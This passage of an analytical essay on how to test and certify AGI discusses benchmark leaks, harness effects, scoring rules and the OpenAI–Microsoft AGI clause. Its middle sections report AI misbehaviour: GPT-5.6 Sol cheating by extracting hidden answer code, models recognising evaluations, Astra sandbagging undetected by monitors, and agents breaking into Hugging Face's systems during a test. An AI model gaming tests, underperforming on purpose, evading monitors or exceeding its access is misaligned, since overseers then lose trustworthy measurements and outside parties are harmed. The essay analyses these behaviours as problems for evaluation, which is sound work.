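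Human graders can judge open-ended work, but they make mistakes and disagree. If each grader wrongly rejects good work 10% of the time, a perfect system scores only 90% with one grader and about 99% with a majority vote of five independent graders. Graders from the same profession may not be independent, though, because they may share prejudices and make the same mistakes.

Five graders per project would be expensive. GDPval's graders spent more than an hour grading work that takes an expert seven hours. At the same ratio, grading a month's work would take about 24 hours, so five graders would spend about 310,000 hours on 2,596 projects. Testers can reuse a human baseline, but they would have to pay for grading again for each system.

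METR's November update includes a small example of human grading, in which METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. This is a realistic test because the graders would use the work. But only METR can judge what is useful to METR, and a company that stood to lose money from the verdict could easily dispute it.

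### How test sets wear out

A test set stops being useful when models have seen the answers. OpenAI became suspicious about SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter that its description did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning included information from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about the benchmark and found that all of them could reproduce details of some problems or solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark 18 months after publishing it.

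Even if its tasks never leak, a benchmark can become so easy that it can no longer rank new models. On SWE-Bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, none of six leading models could solve more than 2% of it. METR released its expanded suite at the end of January 2026 and described it as nearly saturated in its February progress report (METR, 2026).

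Saturation matters less for a test of the example bar, because the test is meant to detect a system that passes nearly everything, but leaks matter more because the test has to stay secret for years. A certifier who tests a model on its developer's servers sends the tasks to the company with the biggest stake in the result. Developers can also train on similar tasks without seeing the real ones. METR points out that they can turn any automatically gradable task into training material, so a test overestimates real ability unless it is more realistic than the developers' own training tasks.

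Replacing the whole set every year would take another 430,000 hours of human work each time, or 1.3 million for the 181-task version. Testers can make a set last longer by revealing tasks one at a time and stopping once a system has failed too many. If they allow no failures, a system with an 80% success rate uses up only five tasks on average. Only systems close to the bar would then use up the whole set.

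### Partial credit and records of real use

Partial credit seems like an obvious way to get more information from each long task. When Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, its best attempts passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Under a strict rule these attempts fail, while Epoch considers them near-perfect. The partial score shows more precisely how close the system came.

Testing a project's steps separately doesn't reduce the amount of work needed to show 95% success. Suppose a month-long project consists of 20 steps and succeeds only if every step does. A 95% success rate for the project then requires a success rate of about 99.74% for each step. Showing that rate takes about 1,170 successful steps in a row, which is as much work as 59 projects. Testing the steps separately might even make the result less reliable, because each step would start from correct work instead of from the system's own earlier mistakes.

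Partial credit is more useful for systems still well below the bar, since it can show whether they fail at the beginning of a project or near the end. It can mislead in the final decision, because a system that completes 95% of every project would average 95% without finishing any of them.

Records of real use could provide much larger samples at little extra cost. A company that had already given a system 1,000 independent month-long projects could show a success rate above 95% with as many as 38 failures. Nobody would have to write tasks or pay for a human baseline, and the projects would include the interruptions and vague instructions that tests leave out.

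The records available so far suggest that AI performs less well in real use than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examined data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend would predict. Naam concludes that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research.

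That conclusion may be too strong, since employees decide which tasks to give the system. If they give it harder work as it improves, its success rate can stay the same while its abilities grow. If they give it only work they expect it to do well, the record makes it look better than it is. They may also correct the system, so a finished project doesn't prove the system could have done it alone. A certifier could reduce these problems by assigning a random sample of real projects to the system and recording every human intervention, but the company would have to risk some of those projects failing.

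Outsiders also have trouble checking such records. In 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most convincing, and METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

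## How test conditions change the result

A certifier with enough sound tasks still has to decide how to run them. Whether a model meets a threshold also depends on its harness, its budget and the rule for scoring its output. In 2026, changing only the harness or only the scoring rule moved a model's score from well below a plausible pass mark to well above it.

### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. The score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, gives results for the same model in two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

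| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With a pass mark of 90%, Astra fails at every effort level in one harness and passes at every level in the other.

The harnesses differ in the information they retain for the model. The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every developer's models, and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, which OpenAI calls compaction.

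OpenAI had argued for these settings in July. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again before each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI considers these settings the fairer test because it trains its models to work this way and uses the same settings in its products.

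ARC Prize treats the Standard score, 62.7%, as the one to compare across developers, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under Standard conditions. Comparing scores from the two different harnesses is misleading. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by the technology news site TNW, discusses a widely repeated example that compared Astra's adapter score of 99.9% with Sol's standard score of 7.8%. TNW had made the same mistake in its own launch coverage.

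For a threshold about replacing workers, OpenAI has the better case. Employers will use whatever harness works best, so a test that repeatedly discards the model's reasoning would understate what it can do at work. But ARC Prize's position matters if AGI means a system that can handle unfamiliar work, because a harness can contain part of the solution. A map of each game would do that, while retained reasoning and compaction aren't specific to puzzles.

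Results are harder to interpret when the model can use tools. In another harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could run code, and it wrote a maze solver and a program to predict patrol movements. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together, and notes that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. The software vendor Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the vendor's own harness, compared with 30.16% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. This is a company's claim about its own product, but it suggests that Astra is not the only model whose score differs greatly between harnesses.

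A better harness can also appear after the test. Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled without any change to the model, so a new harness can make an earlier verdict that a system is not AGI wrong. A threshold therefore needs a rule for retesting old models in new harnesses.

### How to score a shortcut

When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's 50% time horizon depended on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated in the same type of harness.

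| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose the example bar required a success rate of 50% instead of 95% on month-long tasks. Sol would fall short of the required 167 hours by a factor of 15 under METR's usual rule, but would pass if cheating counted as success.

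METR considers none of the three numbers robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or nearly six working years. The 270-hour figure is far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure. Even the 11.3-hour figure depends on how well METR detected the cheating. METR instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the usual rule puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos Preview.

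Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a threshold about replacing workers, since a client who receives a faked result has not received the work. But it may understate a system's ability, because a system that took a shortcut might have managed without it. Anthropic found some evidence of this with Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. It flagged 11 answers that the model had reached in unintended ways, removed the leaks and reran those problems. The model still answered eight correctly.

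Rerunning is probably the best rule, but on the example bar each rerun is another month-long project, and the system may find a different loophole. Even rare cheating can change the result. The 181-task test allows four failures per occupation, so a system that cheated on five tasks would fail even if it did the other 176 perfectly.

The certifier also has to standardize the instructions. METR believes that the harness prompts and the exact wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats, so one sentence about what is forbidden could change the verdict.

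### Money, time and attempts

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a test of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. Five models each got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four models solved none.

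Epoch also ran less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68. Those attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

One of the three additional solutions came from the benchmark run itself. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness charged for it at Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs afterwards and excluded a disproof that had cost $405. If OpenAI had set its prices 26% lower, the disproof would have fit the budget and Astra would have scored three. The budget tool also showed about $160 when Astra had actually spent $300, and Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that the model might have behaved differently with the true figure.

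Chance also affects the result. Astra solved two of its five solved conjectures in only one of three attempts each, so a single attempt could easily have missed them. But repeated attempts did not help with most of the other 63. Epoch ran Astra on 56 of them two to five times each, 172 attempts in total, and it solved none.

A dollar limit makes a threshold depend on prices, which can change overnight for a given model. Limiting computation directly avoids this, but then the threshold no longer tracks whether the system is worth paying for. For the example threshold, a natural limit is the cost of hiring the professional, which at $100 an hour is $16,700 per month-long task.

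Multiple attempts need a separate rule. In mathematics, a proof checker can pick out a correct proof from many failed ones, so counting the best attempt is reasonable. Most professional work has no such checker. If a certifier allowed five independent attempts per project and counted the best, a system with a 50% success rate would succeed on 97% of projects and meet the 95% requirement, but its client would still have to find the good version among the five.

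Testers sometimes exceed their own limits. ARC Prize's testing policy caps each run at $10,000, but all 12 Astra runs in the table cost between $17,332 and $49,791. This does little harm on a leaderboard, though a company that lost a contractual right because of such a run would object.

### Recognising a test and underperforming

A test result is informative about real use only if the system behaves the same way in both. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness, and several measurements suggest it is growing. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during its training.

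*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that figure in its survey of earlier work and also measures the ability in 12 models. Each model classified 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

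When asked about the motivation behind a task, GPT-5.4 classified at most 5% of the transcripts from GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, as tests. It classified more than 89% of the same transcripts as tests when asked about their origin. A model can evidently identify a benchmark even when the tasks are realistic.

Asking a model directly whether it is being tested probably gives an upper limit on its test awareness, since it may not consider the question unprompted. Unprompted mentions of testing are rare in some settings. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found them in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found an extremely low rate, but warns that models may be aware of a test without mentioning it. Anthropic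 similarly concluded that its model Mythos 5 had significant test awareness that was "not always verbalized".

Researchers disagree about how much this awareness changes behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises the evidence. In a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. But Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models, and Anthropic saw only modest effects in Claude Opus 4.8. This uncertainty has already affected one assessment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

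Most of this research is about whether models behave safely, whereas an AGI threshold is about what they can do. A system could distort a capability test by sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in adversarial tests, Astra could sandbag without OpenAI's monitors detecting it. These tests pushed the model to evade monitoring, so they are evidence that it can hide underperformance, but not that it does so on its own initiative.

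Even a modest chance of sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, makes a failed test much less informative. Suppose a certifier initially thinks a system is equally likely to meet the bar or fall short. An honest system that meets the bar fails the test 5% of the time, and one that falls short always fails. Without sandbagging, the probability that a system meets the bar after failing the test is about 5%. If there is a 30% chance that a capable system would sandbag, that probability rises to about 25%.

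Passing is stronger evidence than failing, provided the system did not cheat, because a system cannot do 59 months' worth of projects well by accident. A developer can also make a model fail, even if the model is not sandbagging, for example by giving it a weak harness or a low effort setting. If reaching AGI would bring the developer new restrictions or take away one of its rights, the certifier should choose the harness and effort setting. Testing on a random sample of real projects would also help, since little would distinguish the test from ordinary work.

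### From the test to real use

The amount of human help can differ between tests and real use. In Epoch's tests, models worked on the Erdős conjectures without guidance, whereas Adamczewski and Bloom complain that announcements of AI results in mathematics often leave the extent of human guidance unclear. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs. It reports solutions from outside its official runs as context but does not count them towards any model's score. A threshold based on autonomous work also needs to keep unguided results separate from other results.

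A test can also be unrealistic if it allows too little help. A new employee can ask what the client meant, so a test that forbids such questions is harder than the job. The example bar could allow testers to answer questions that a client would normally answer, but not to correct the work.

Systems in tests often have less access than they would in use. Epoch cut its models off from the network and gave them an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. This prevents leaks and suits mathematics, but a system doing bookkeeping would need email, the bank's website and colleagues who reply. Giving an unproven system a month of such access is risky. OpenAI introduced stricter controls on testing after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Such controls make tests safer but may also make them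 less like the work the system would do in use.

Safeguards create a gap in the opposite direction, because the version that customers get may refuse tasks that the underlying model can do. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI notes that its published cyber results for Astra reflect a special access programme, not the default version. The default version might not do the job for a security firm. METR received both the final version of Sol and a "railfree" version, which presumably refuses less.

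Which version of a model to test depends on the purpose of the threshold. If the concern is jobs, the certifier should test the version employers can buy and count any task it refuses as not done. If the concern is danger, the certifier should test the model without safeguards, since somebody may steal the model or find a way around the safeguards.

### Conditions to fix in advance

The example bar specifies none of these conditions. The table gives one possible set for a version of the bar that is about replacing workers.

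| Condition | Possible rule for the example bar |
|---|---|
| System | One named version, unchanged throughout the test |
| Harness | Available to ordinary customers, and not written for the test |
| Effort and budget | The certifier sets the effort, up to $16,700 per task at published prices on a fixed date |
| Time | One calendar month per task |
| Attempts | One per task; the system may retry within it but submits once |
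| Cheating | Counts as failure, with one rerun after the certifier closes the loophole |
| Human help | Answers that a client would normally give, all recorded |
| Access | The software, accounts and contacts that a new employee would get, in a contained copy where necessary |
| Safeguards | As sold; refusals count as failures |
| Failed test | Recorded as "not shown", with a retest when the harness improves |

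The single-version rule is stricter than it looks because abilities demonstrated by several systems may not all exist in one, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out. For example, OpenAI attributed a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations to an internal model more capable than Astra, and used Astra to formalise and verify it. Developers also update models often, so they would have to keep the version being tested running until the test ended.

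A government worried about danger would change several rows. It would test without safeguards, allow the best harness anyone has built, and probably count at least some cheating as a sign of ability, since extracting hidden source code takes skill. It might also allow many attempts, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

Testing both versions of the bar would be expensive. If every task used its whole budget, the computing for one run of the 2,596-task test would cost as much as the human baseline, not counting grading. A cheaper plan is to run a small sample of tasks under each set of conditions, then run the full test only under conditions where the system comes close to passing.

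The written conditions will eventually become outdated, as ARC Prize's harness arguably did. The parties could let the certifier adopt a new harness for future tests but not rescore old ones, and require a few months' notice of any change. Otherwise each side could wait for a result and then argue about the settings.

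## Who declares that AGI has been reached

After the tests, a certifier has to declare whether the system meets the threshold. For nearly seven years, valuable rights in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on such a declaration. The companies first changed who would make the declaration, then replaced the AGI trigger with fixed dates.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

In July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The wording implied that Microsoft's licence would not cover AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the AGI clause from that announcement onwards. OpenAI's public definition of AGI at the time, in its Charter, referred to "most economically valuable work".

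According to VentureBeat, OpenAI had stated on its website by 2023 that the six members of its nonprofit board would determine when the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not apply to such a system. Three of the six ran the company: Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who was then the chairman.

Two lawyers told VentureBeat that it was unusual for a board to decide a question such as whether AGI has been reached. One of them, Suzy Fulton, pointed out that OpenAI wanted most directors to be independent and hold no equity, and that the board owed its duty to the mission. The other, Anthony Casey of the University of Chicago, saw no legal obstacle but thought the arrangement could lead to a "big dispute", because Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict directly with the nonprofit's mission.

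The board may have had less discretion than the website suggested. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to Willison, the documents described a 2023 agreement under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

Profit is easier to measure than "most economically valuable work", but it is not a reliable measure of how much of that work a system can do. A company could earn $100 billion from one excellent advertising product, while a system that could do every job might earn little if competitors sold equally good ones cheaply. The reported wording refers to the ability to generate profits, so OpenAI might not have had to earn the money first. In that case, the certifier would have had to judge a financial forecast.

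On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced a new agreement (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would verify the declaration. Microsoft's licence for models and products would last through 2032 and include models developed after AGI, so a declaration could no longer end its access to them. Microsoft could also pursue AGI itself, which the earlier terms had ruled out until 2030, according to The Decoder.

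The technology columnist M.G. Siegler considered the panel an improvement because letting OpenAI's board decide had been a "huge conflict of interest". But he asked who would be on the panel, and how its members could define AGI when nobody else could, including the two companies.

In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, the companies confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed. On 27 April, they announced terms that do not mention AGI.

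| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can sell its products | API (access for software developers) only on Microsoft's Azure cloud until AGI | Any cloud, but usually first on Azure |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a cap on the total |
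| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |

### What an early declaration was worth

Under the original terms, an early declaration would have let OpenAI keep its most valuable technology to itself. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion according to Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence*, stood to gain from a later declaration. The profit definition favoured Microsoft because it postponed the declaration until OpenAI could make very large profits for its early investors.

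The October 2025 terms reduced these stakes but did not remove them. If the panel had verified AGI, OpenAI could have stopped its revenue-share payments, sold its API through other clouds and withheld its research methods. Microsoft had smaller reasons to welcome a declaration, which would have ended a limit on the computing power it could use to develop AGI from OpenAI's technology. Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI, so it would have recovered part of anything OpenAI saved.

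If the payments had come to $5 billion a year, each month's delay in verifying AGI would have cost OpenAI about $420 million. The $43 million human baseline for the 2,596-task test described earlier would have equaled about three days of payments, so both companies could have afforded to challenge every task and grader.

The panel also protected Microsoft against false alarms more than it protected anyone against AGI going undeclared. According to the announcement, the panel was to verify AGI after OpenAI declared it. If OpenAI had preferred to say nothing, for example because a declaration could attract regulators, neither Microsoft nor the panel had any announced way to start the process.

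### Why the companies chose dates instead

In identical announcements of the April 2026 terms, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) said they wanted simplicity, flexibility and certainty. They described the remaining payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" but did not explain why they had dropped the AGI condition. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out, the public documents don't establish that the companies found the trigger unworkable.

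OpenAI and Microsoft might both have preferred a date because they don't need a panel to determine when 2030 has ended, and investors can estimate what the payments will cost. The date also divides the risk. Microsoft benefits if AGI arrives in 2027, since OpenAI may keep paying for three more years, while OpenAI saves up to a decade of payments if AGI doesn't arrive until 2040. OpenAI also immediately gained the right to sell all its products through any cloud, so it no longer needed an AGI declaration for that.

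The contract mainly divided money and commercial rights, so a date was an adequate substitute. A date would not work for a rule meant to prevent harm, because a dangerous system could arrive years earlier.

The companies never included the contractual definition in their announcements, even when they confirmed in February 2026 that it was unchanged. Nor did they announce who would be on the panel, who would choose its members, what evidence the panel would see, how long it would have or whether either company could appeal. Outsiders have never seen the test, so they cannot tell whether the $100 billion figure still applied in 2026 or whether the test would have worked.

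### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes this answer as reported by The New Stack and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

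Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was less cautious and posted that "AGI has arrived". He added that 400,000 GPUs, the chips Nvidia sells for AI, were "coming online next", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*. Both men's companies benefit if customers and investors believe them, which is a good reason not to let either man certify AGI, even though it doesn't make their claims false.

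News outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI had declared AGI. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI's president said AGI had arrived, but according to the opinion piece in Entrepreneur, OpenAI itself had never made that claim. If the October 2025 terms had still applied, the two companies might have had to argue about whether a president's personal opinion at a press briefing counted as a declaration by OpenAI.

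The definition was also unclear. The Next Web gives OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans, while the Charter's definition is based on economically valuable work. Fortune (2026) reports that Brockman associated the start of the AGI era with a system's ability to use a computer as a person does. A system could meet Brockman's standard and still be a poor lawyer or accountant.

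The AGI Society, which publishes a journal and runs a conference on AGI, found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, test or threshold of evidence. It therefore compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. These include Turing's imitation game, the Lovelace Test (whether a system creates something its designers can't explain from how they designed it) and Nilsson's Employment Test.

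The comparison does not produce a verdict, because whether Astra passes depends on the test. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 72.6% on the OSWorld 2.0 test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. For some tests, nobody has evaluated Astra directly. The AGI Society's evidence for the imitation game, for instance, comes from earlier GPT models. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage regard eight successes on their list of ten tasks as strong evidence of generality, but nobody has agreed to treat that list as decisive.

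Some researchers think the claim that AGI has been reached is right, or even overdue. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that AGI arrived when models mastered language, because they could then do an open-ended range of things without specific training. He separates generality from the level of intelligence. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. His argument supports the claim that AGI exists, but not the claim that Astra marks its arrival.

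Others set a higher standard. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet or use vast computing power for a simple query. Ben Goertzel, who helped establish AGI as a research field, uses Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. He thinks it lacks a creative spark. Entrepreneur cites the view that AGI is the point at which people can trust a system's output without checking it.

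These objections concern different properties: learning efficiency, creativity and reliability. Bach's objection would still apply to a system that met the example bar, because the bar doesn't limit training data or computing power. The objection about trust is closest to the bar's reliability requirement. Astra also appears to fall far short of the bar on breadth, because it completed only about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

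Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that ARC Prize does not regard a near-perfect score on its puzzle games as proof of AGI. Astra's most publicised score came from those games. ARC Prize has the independence and test results a certifier needs, but it does not claim the authority to declare AGI.

### Auditing a definition and its certifier

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, by J. E. Aguilera Briones, proposes rating each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria to assess whether it can settle such disputes. The table includes three of the published ratings.

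| Criterion | Question | OpenAI Charter | Levels of AGI | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operationalizability | Can independent people apply a test and agree on the result? | Partial | Partial | High |
| Generality | Does it require breadth that nobody can narrow after seeing the results? | Partial | High | High |
| Autonomy | Does it specify whether the system must act on its own? | Partial | High | Partial |
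| Reference standard | Does it specify whom or what the system must match? | Partial | Partial | High |
| Procedural stability | Does the same rule keep its meaning over time? | Partial | Partial | Partial |

A definition's rating depends on whether a certifier could apply it, not on how strict it is. A definition that explicitly accepts systems that wait for prompts can get a high rating on autonomy, because a certifier then knows how to treat them. The Charter gets only a partial rating because it gives no conditions for "highly autonomous" that anyone could check.

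Aguilera Briones doesn't combine the ratings into a total, which would hide the disagreements that the framework is meant to reveal. The contractual definition isn't rated, but the published rules suggest how the reported $100 billion version would do. It would probably get a partial rating for operationalizability, because it names a figure but doesn't say how to prove an ability to earn it. It would get a low rating for generality, because one lucrative product could be enough, and for autonomy, which the reported wording doesn't mention. Replacing a vague phrase with a number thus improves one part of a definition but leaves others as weak as before or weaker.

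The second part of the framework is an unscored audit of the people and institutions behind the definition. It records who wrote the definition, who has an interest in the verdict, who certifies the verdict, whether outsiders can verify or appeal it, and who may revise the rule. Readers should know about any financial interest, although such an interest doesn't make a definition wrong.

Aguilera Briones discusses the OpenAI–Microsoft contract as a case. The table applies all five parts of the audit to its successive versions.

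| Audit question | Board decides (2023) | Panel verifies (October 2025) | Fixed dates (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the definition? | OpenAI wrote the Charter; the profit definition was reportedly in the companies' agreement | Not public | No AGI definition in the announced terms |
| Who gains from the verdict? | OpenAI if early, Microsoft if late | Mostly the same, with lower stakes | Neither, under the announced terms |
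| Who certifies? | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares and the panel verifies | Nobody |
| Can outsiders verify or appeal? | No announced way | The panel verifies; appeal not public | Not needed |
| Who may revise the rule? | The two companies | The two companies | The two companies |

The panel improved certification, but the rest of the audit hardly changed. The two companies could always rewrite the trigger, and did so twice within six months. This is normal for a private contract, but it becomes a problem if a government adopts the same threshold, because the companies could change or abandon it without asking the government. Aguilera Briones recommends that states build the capacity to contest definitions from abroad and refuse revisions, even if they can't write every definition themselves.

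The framework has had little testing. It comes from a single-author preprint, for which Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the rules and assigned the ratings. Nobody has shown that independent raters would reach the same results. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this and discloses a professional interest in governments adopting the paper's recommendations.

The criteria are also designed for deciding whether AGI has arrived, including when that decision determines contractual rights. According to the paper, a rule meant to trigger protective measures early can reasonably accept more false alarms. A definition with weak ratings might therefore be good enough for a warning but not for ending a company's rights.

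### What a credible certifier needs

The certifier first needs the power to begin an assessment without the developer's request. If only the developer can request a verdict, it can prevent one by not asking. A contract could let either party request a test, perhaps once a year, and a law could require tests on a schedule or after a preliminary result.

The certifier needs access to the system and to records of its real use, and permission to publish its reasons. METR got this access when it examined Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. A certifier could keep trade secrets out of its public report but show them to an appeal body.

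Paying for the test is less of an obstacle than it looks, but the money has to be available in advance. The 2,596-task test would cost nearly $120 million at $100 an hour, including the human baseline, five graders per project and the full computing budget for every task. The parties could pay this into a fund beforehand so that neither could stop an unwelcome test by withholding money.

Independent judges of an AI system are hard to find, because many of the people best qualified have worked for its developer or a competitor, or hope to. It would help to bar judges from holding shares in these companies and to require a waiting period before they take a job at one. In commercial disputes, each party often appoints one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. That could work for two companies, but it would not give the public a representative.

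A nonprofit board isn't necessarily independent either. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation controls the company and owns 26% of it, a stake worth about $130 billion at the October 2025 valuation. It will receive additional shares if the share price increases more than tenfold after 15 years. Most of its directors also sit on the company's board. The page no longer includes the statement that the board would determine when OpenAI had reached AGI, and it doesn't name anyone else to do so.

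The certifier also needs a deadline. The system would need a month to complete the full test, and even 500 full-time graders would then need nearly four months to grade it. The rules should specify what happens if the deadline passes without a verdict. A contract could let existing rights continue. If the concern is danger, it seems safer to treat the threshold as crossed until the certifier finishes.

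Finally, whoever loses will want to appeal. An appeal could examine disputed tasks and procedural errors without repeating the whole test, since another month-long round would give the loser an easy way to delay. A contract could require disputed payments to be held in a separate account during the appeal. Safety measures would have to take effect immediately, because a later ruling cannot undo harm that a dangerous system has already caused.

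### What exists so far

No institution described here combines these features. Company safety policies also use capability thresholds, but Aguilera Briones notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both handle certification under these policies internally.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the accord contains voluntary commitments on controls and audits for advanced models. The firm expects that such commitments could gradually influence what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. But an audit of a company's controls doesn't necessarily show whether its system is AGI, because an auditor can establish that the company followed its testing procedure without knowing whether the system can do 90% of non-physical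 occupations.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill before Congress, would establish a Department of Artificial Intelligence to oversee advanced systems and enforce safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A government department could have legal access and a budget, and would not need a developer's permission to act. However, the bill's definition of superintelligence includes AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities "across most fields", so the department would face the same questions about "most" as anyone applying OpenAI's Charter. Both versions of the bill were introduced in September 2026 and went to committee, and neither had become law by November.

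On the day of the accord, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. For now, according to Arnold & Porter, the two terms mean the same thing in US law, so "super intelligence" covers ordinary AI systems as well as very powerful ones. The order gives the president's science and technology assistant until late November 2026 to propose a statutory definition, which only Congress can adopt. Until then, any contract or policy that uses "super intelligence" would need to define it, because the federal meaning sets no threshold above existing AI.

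## Triggers used in company safety policies and in law

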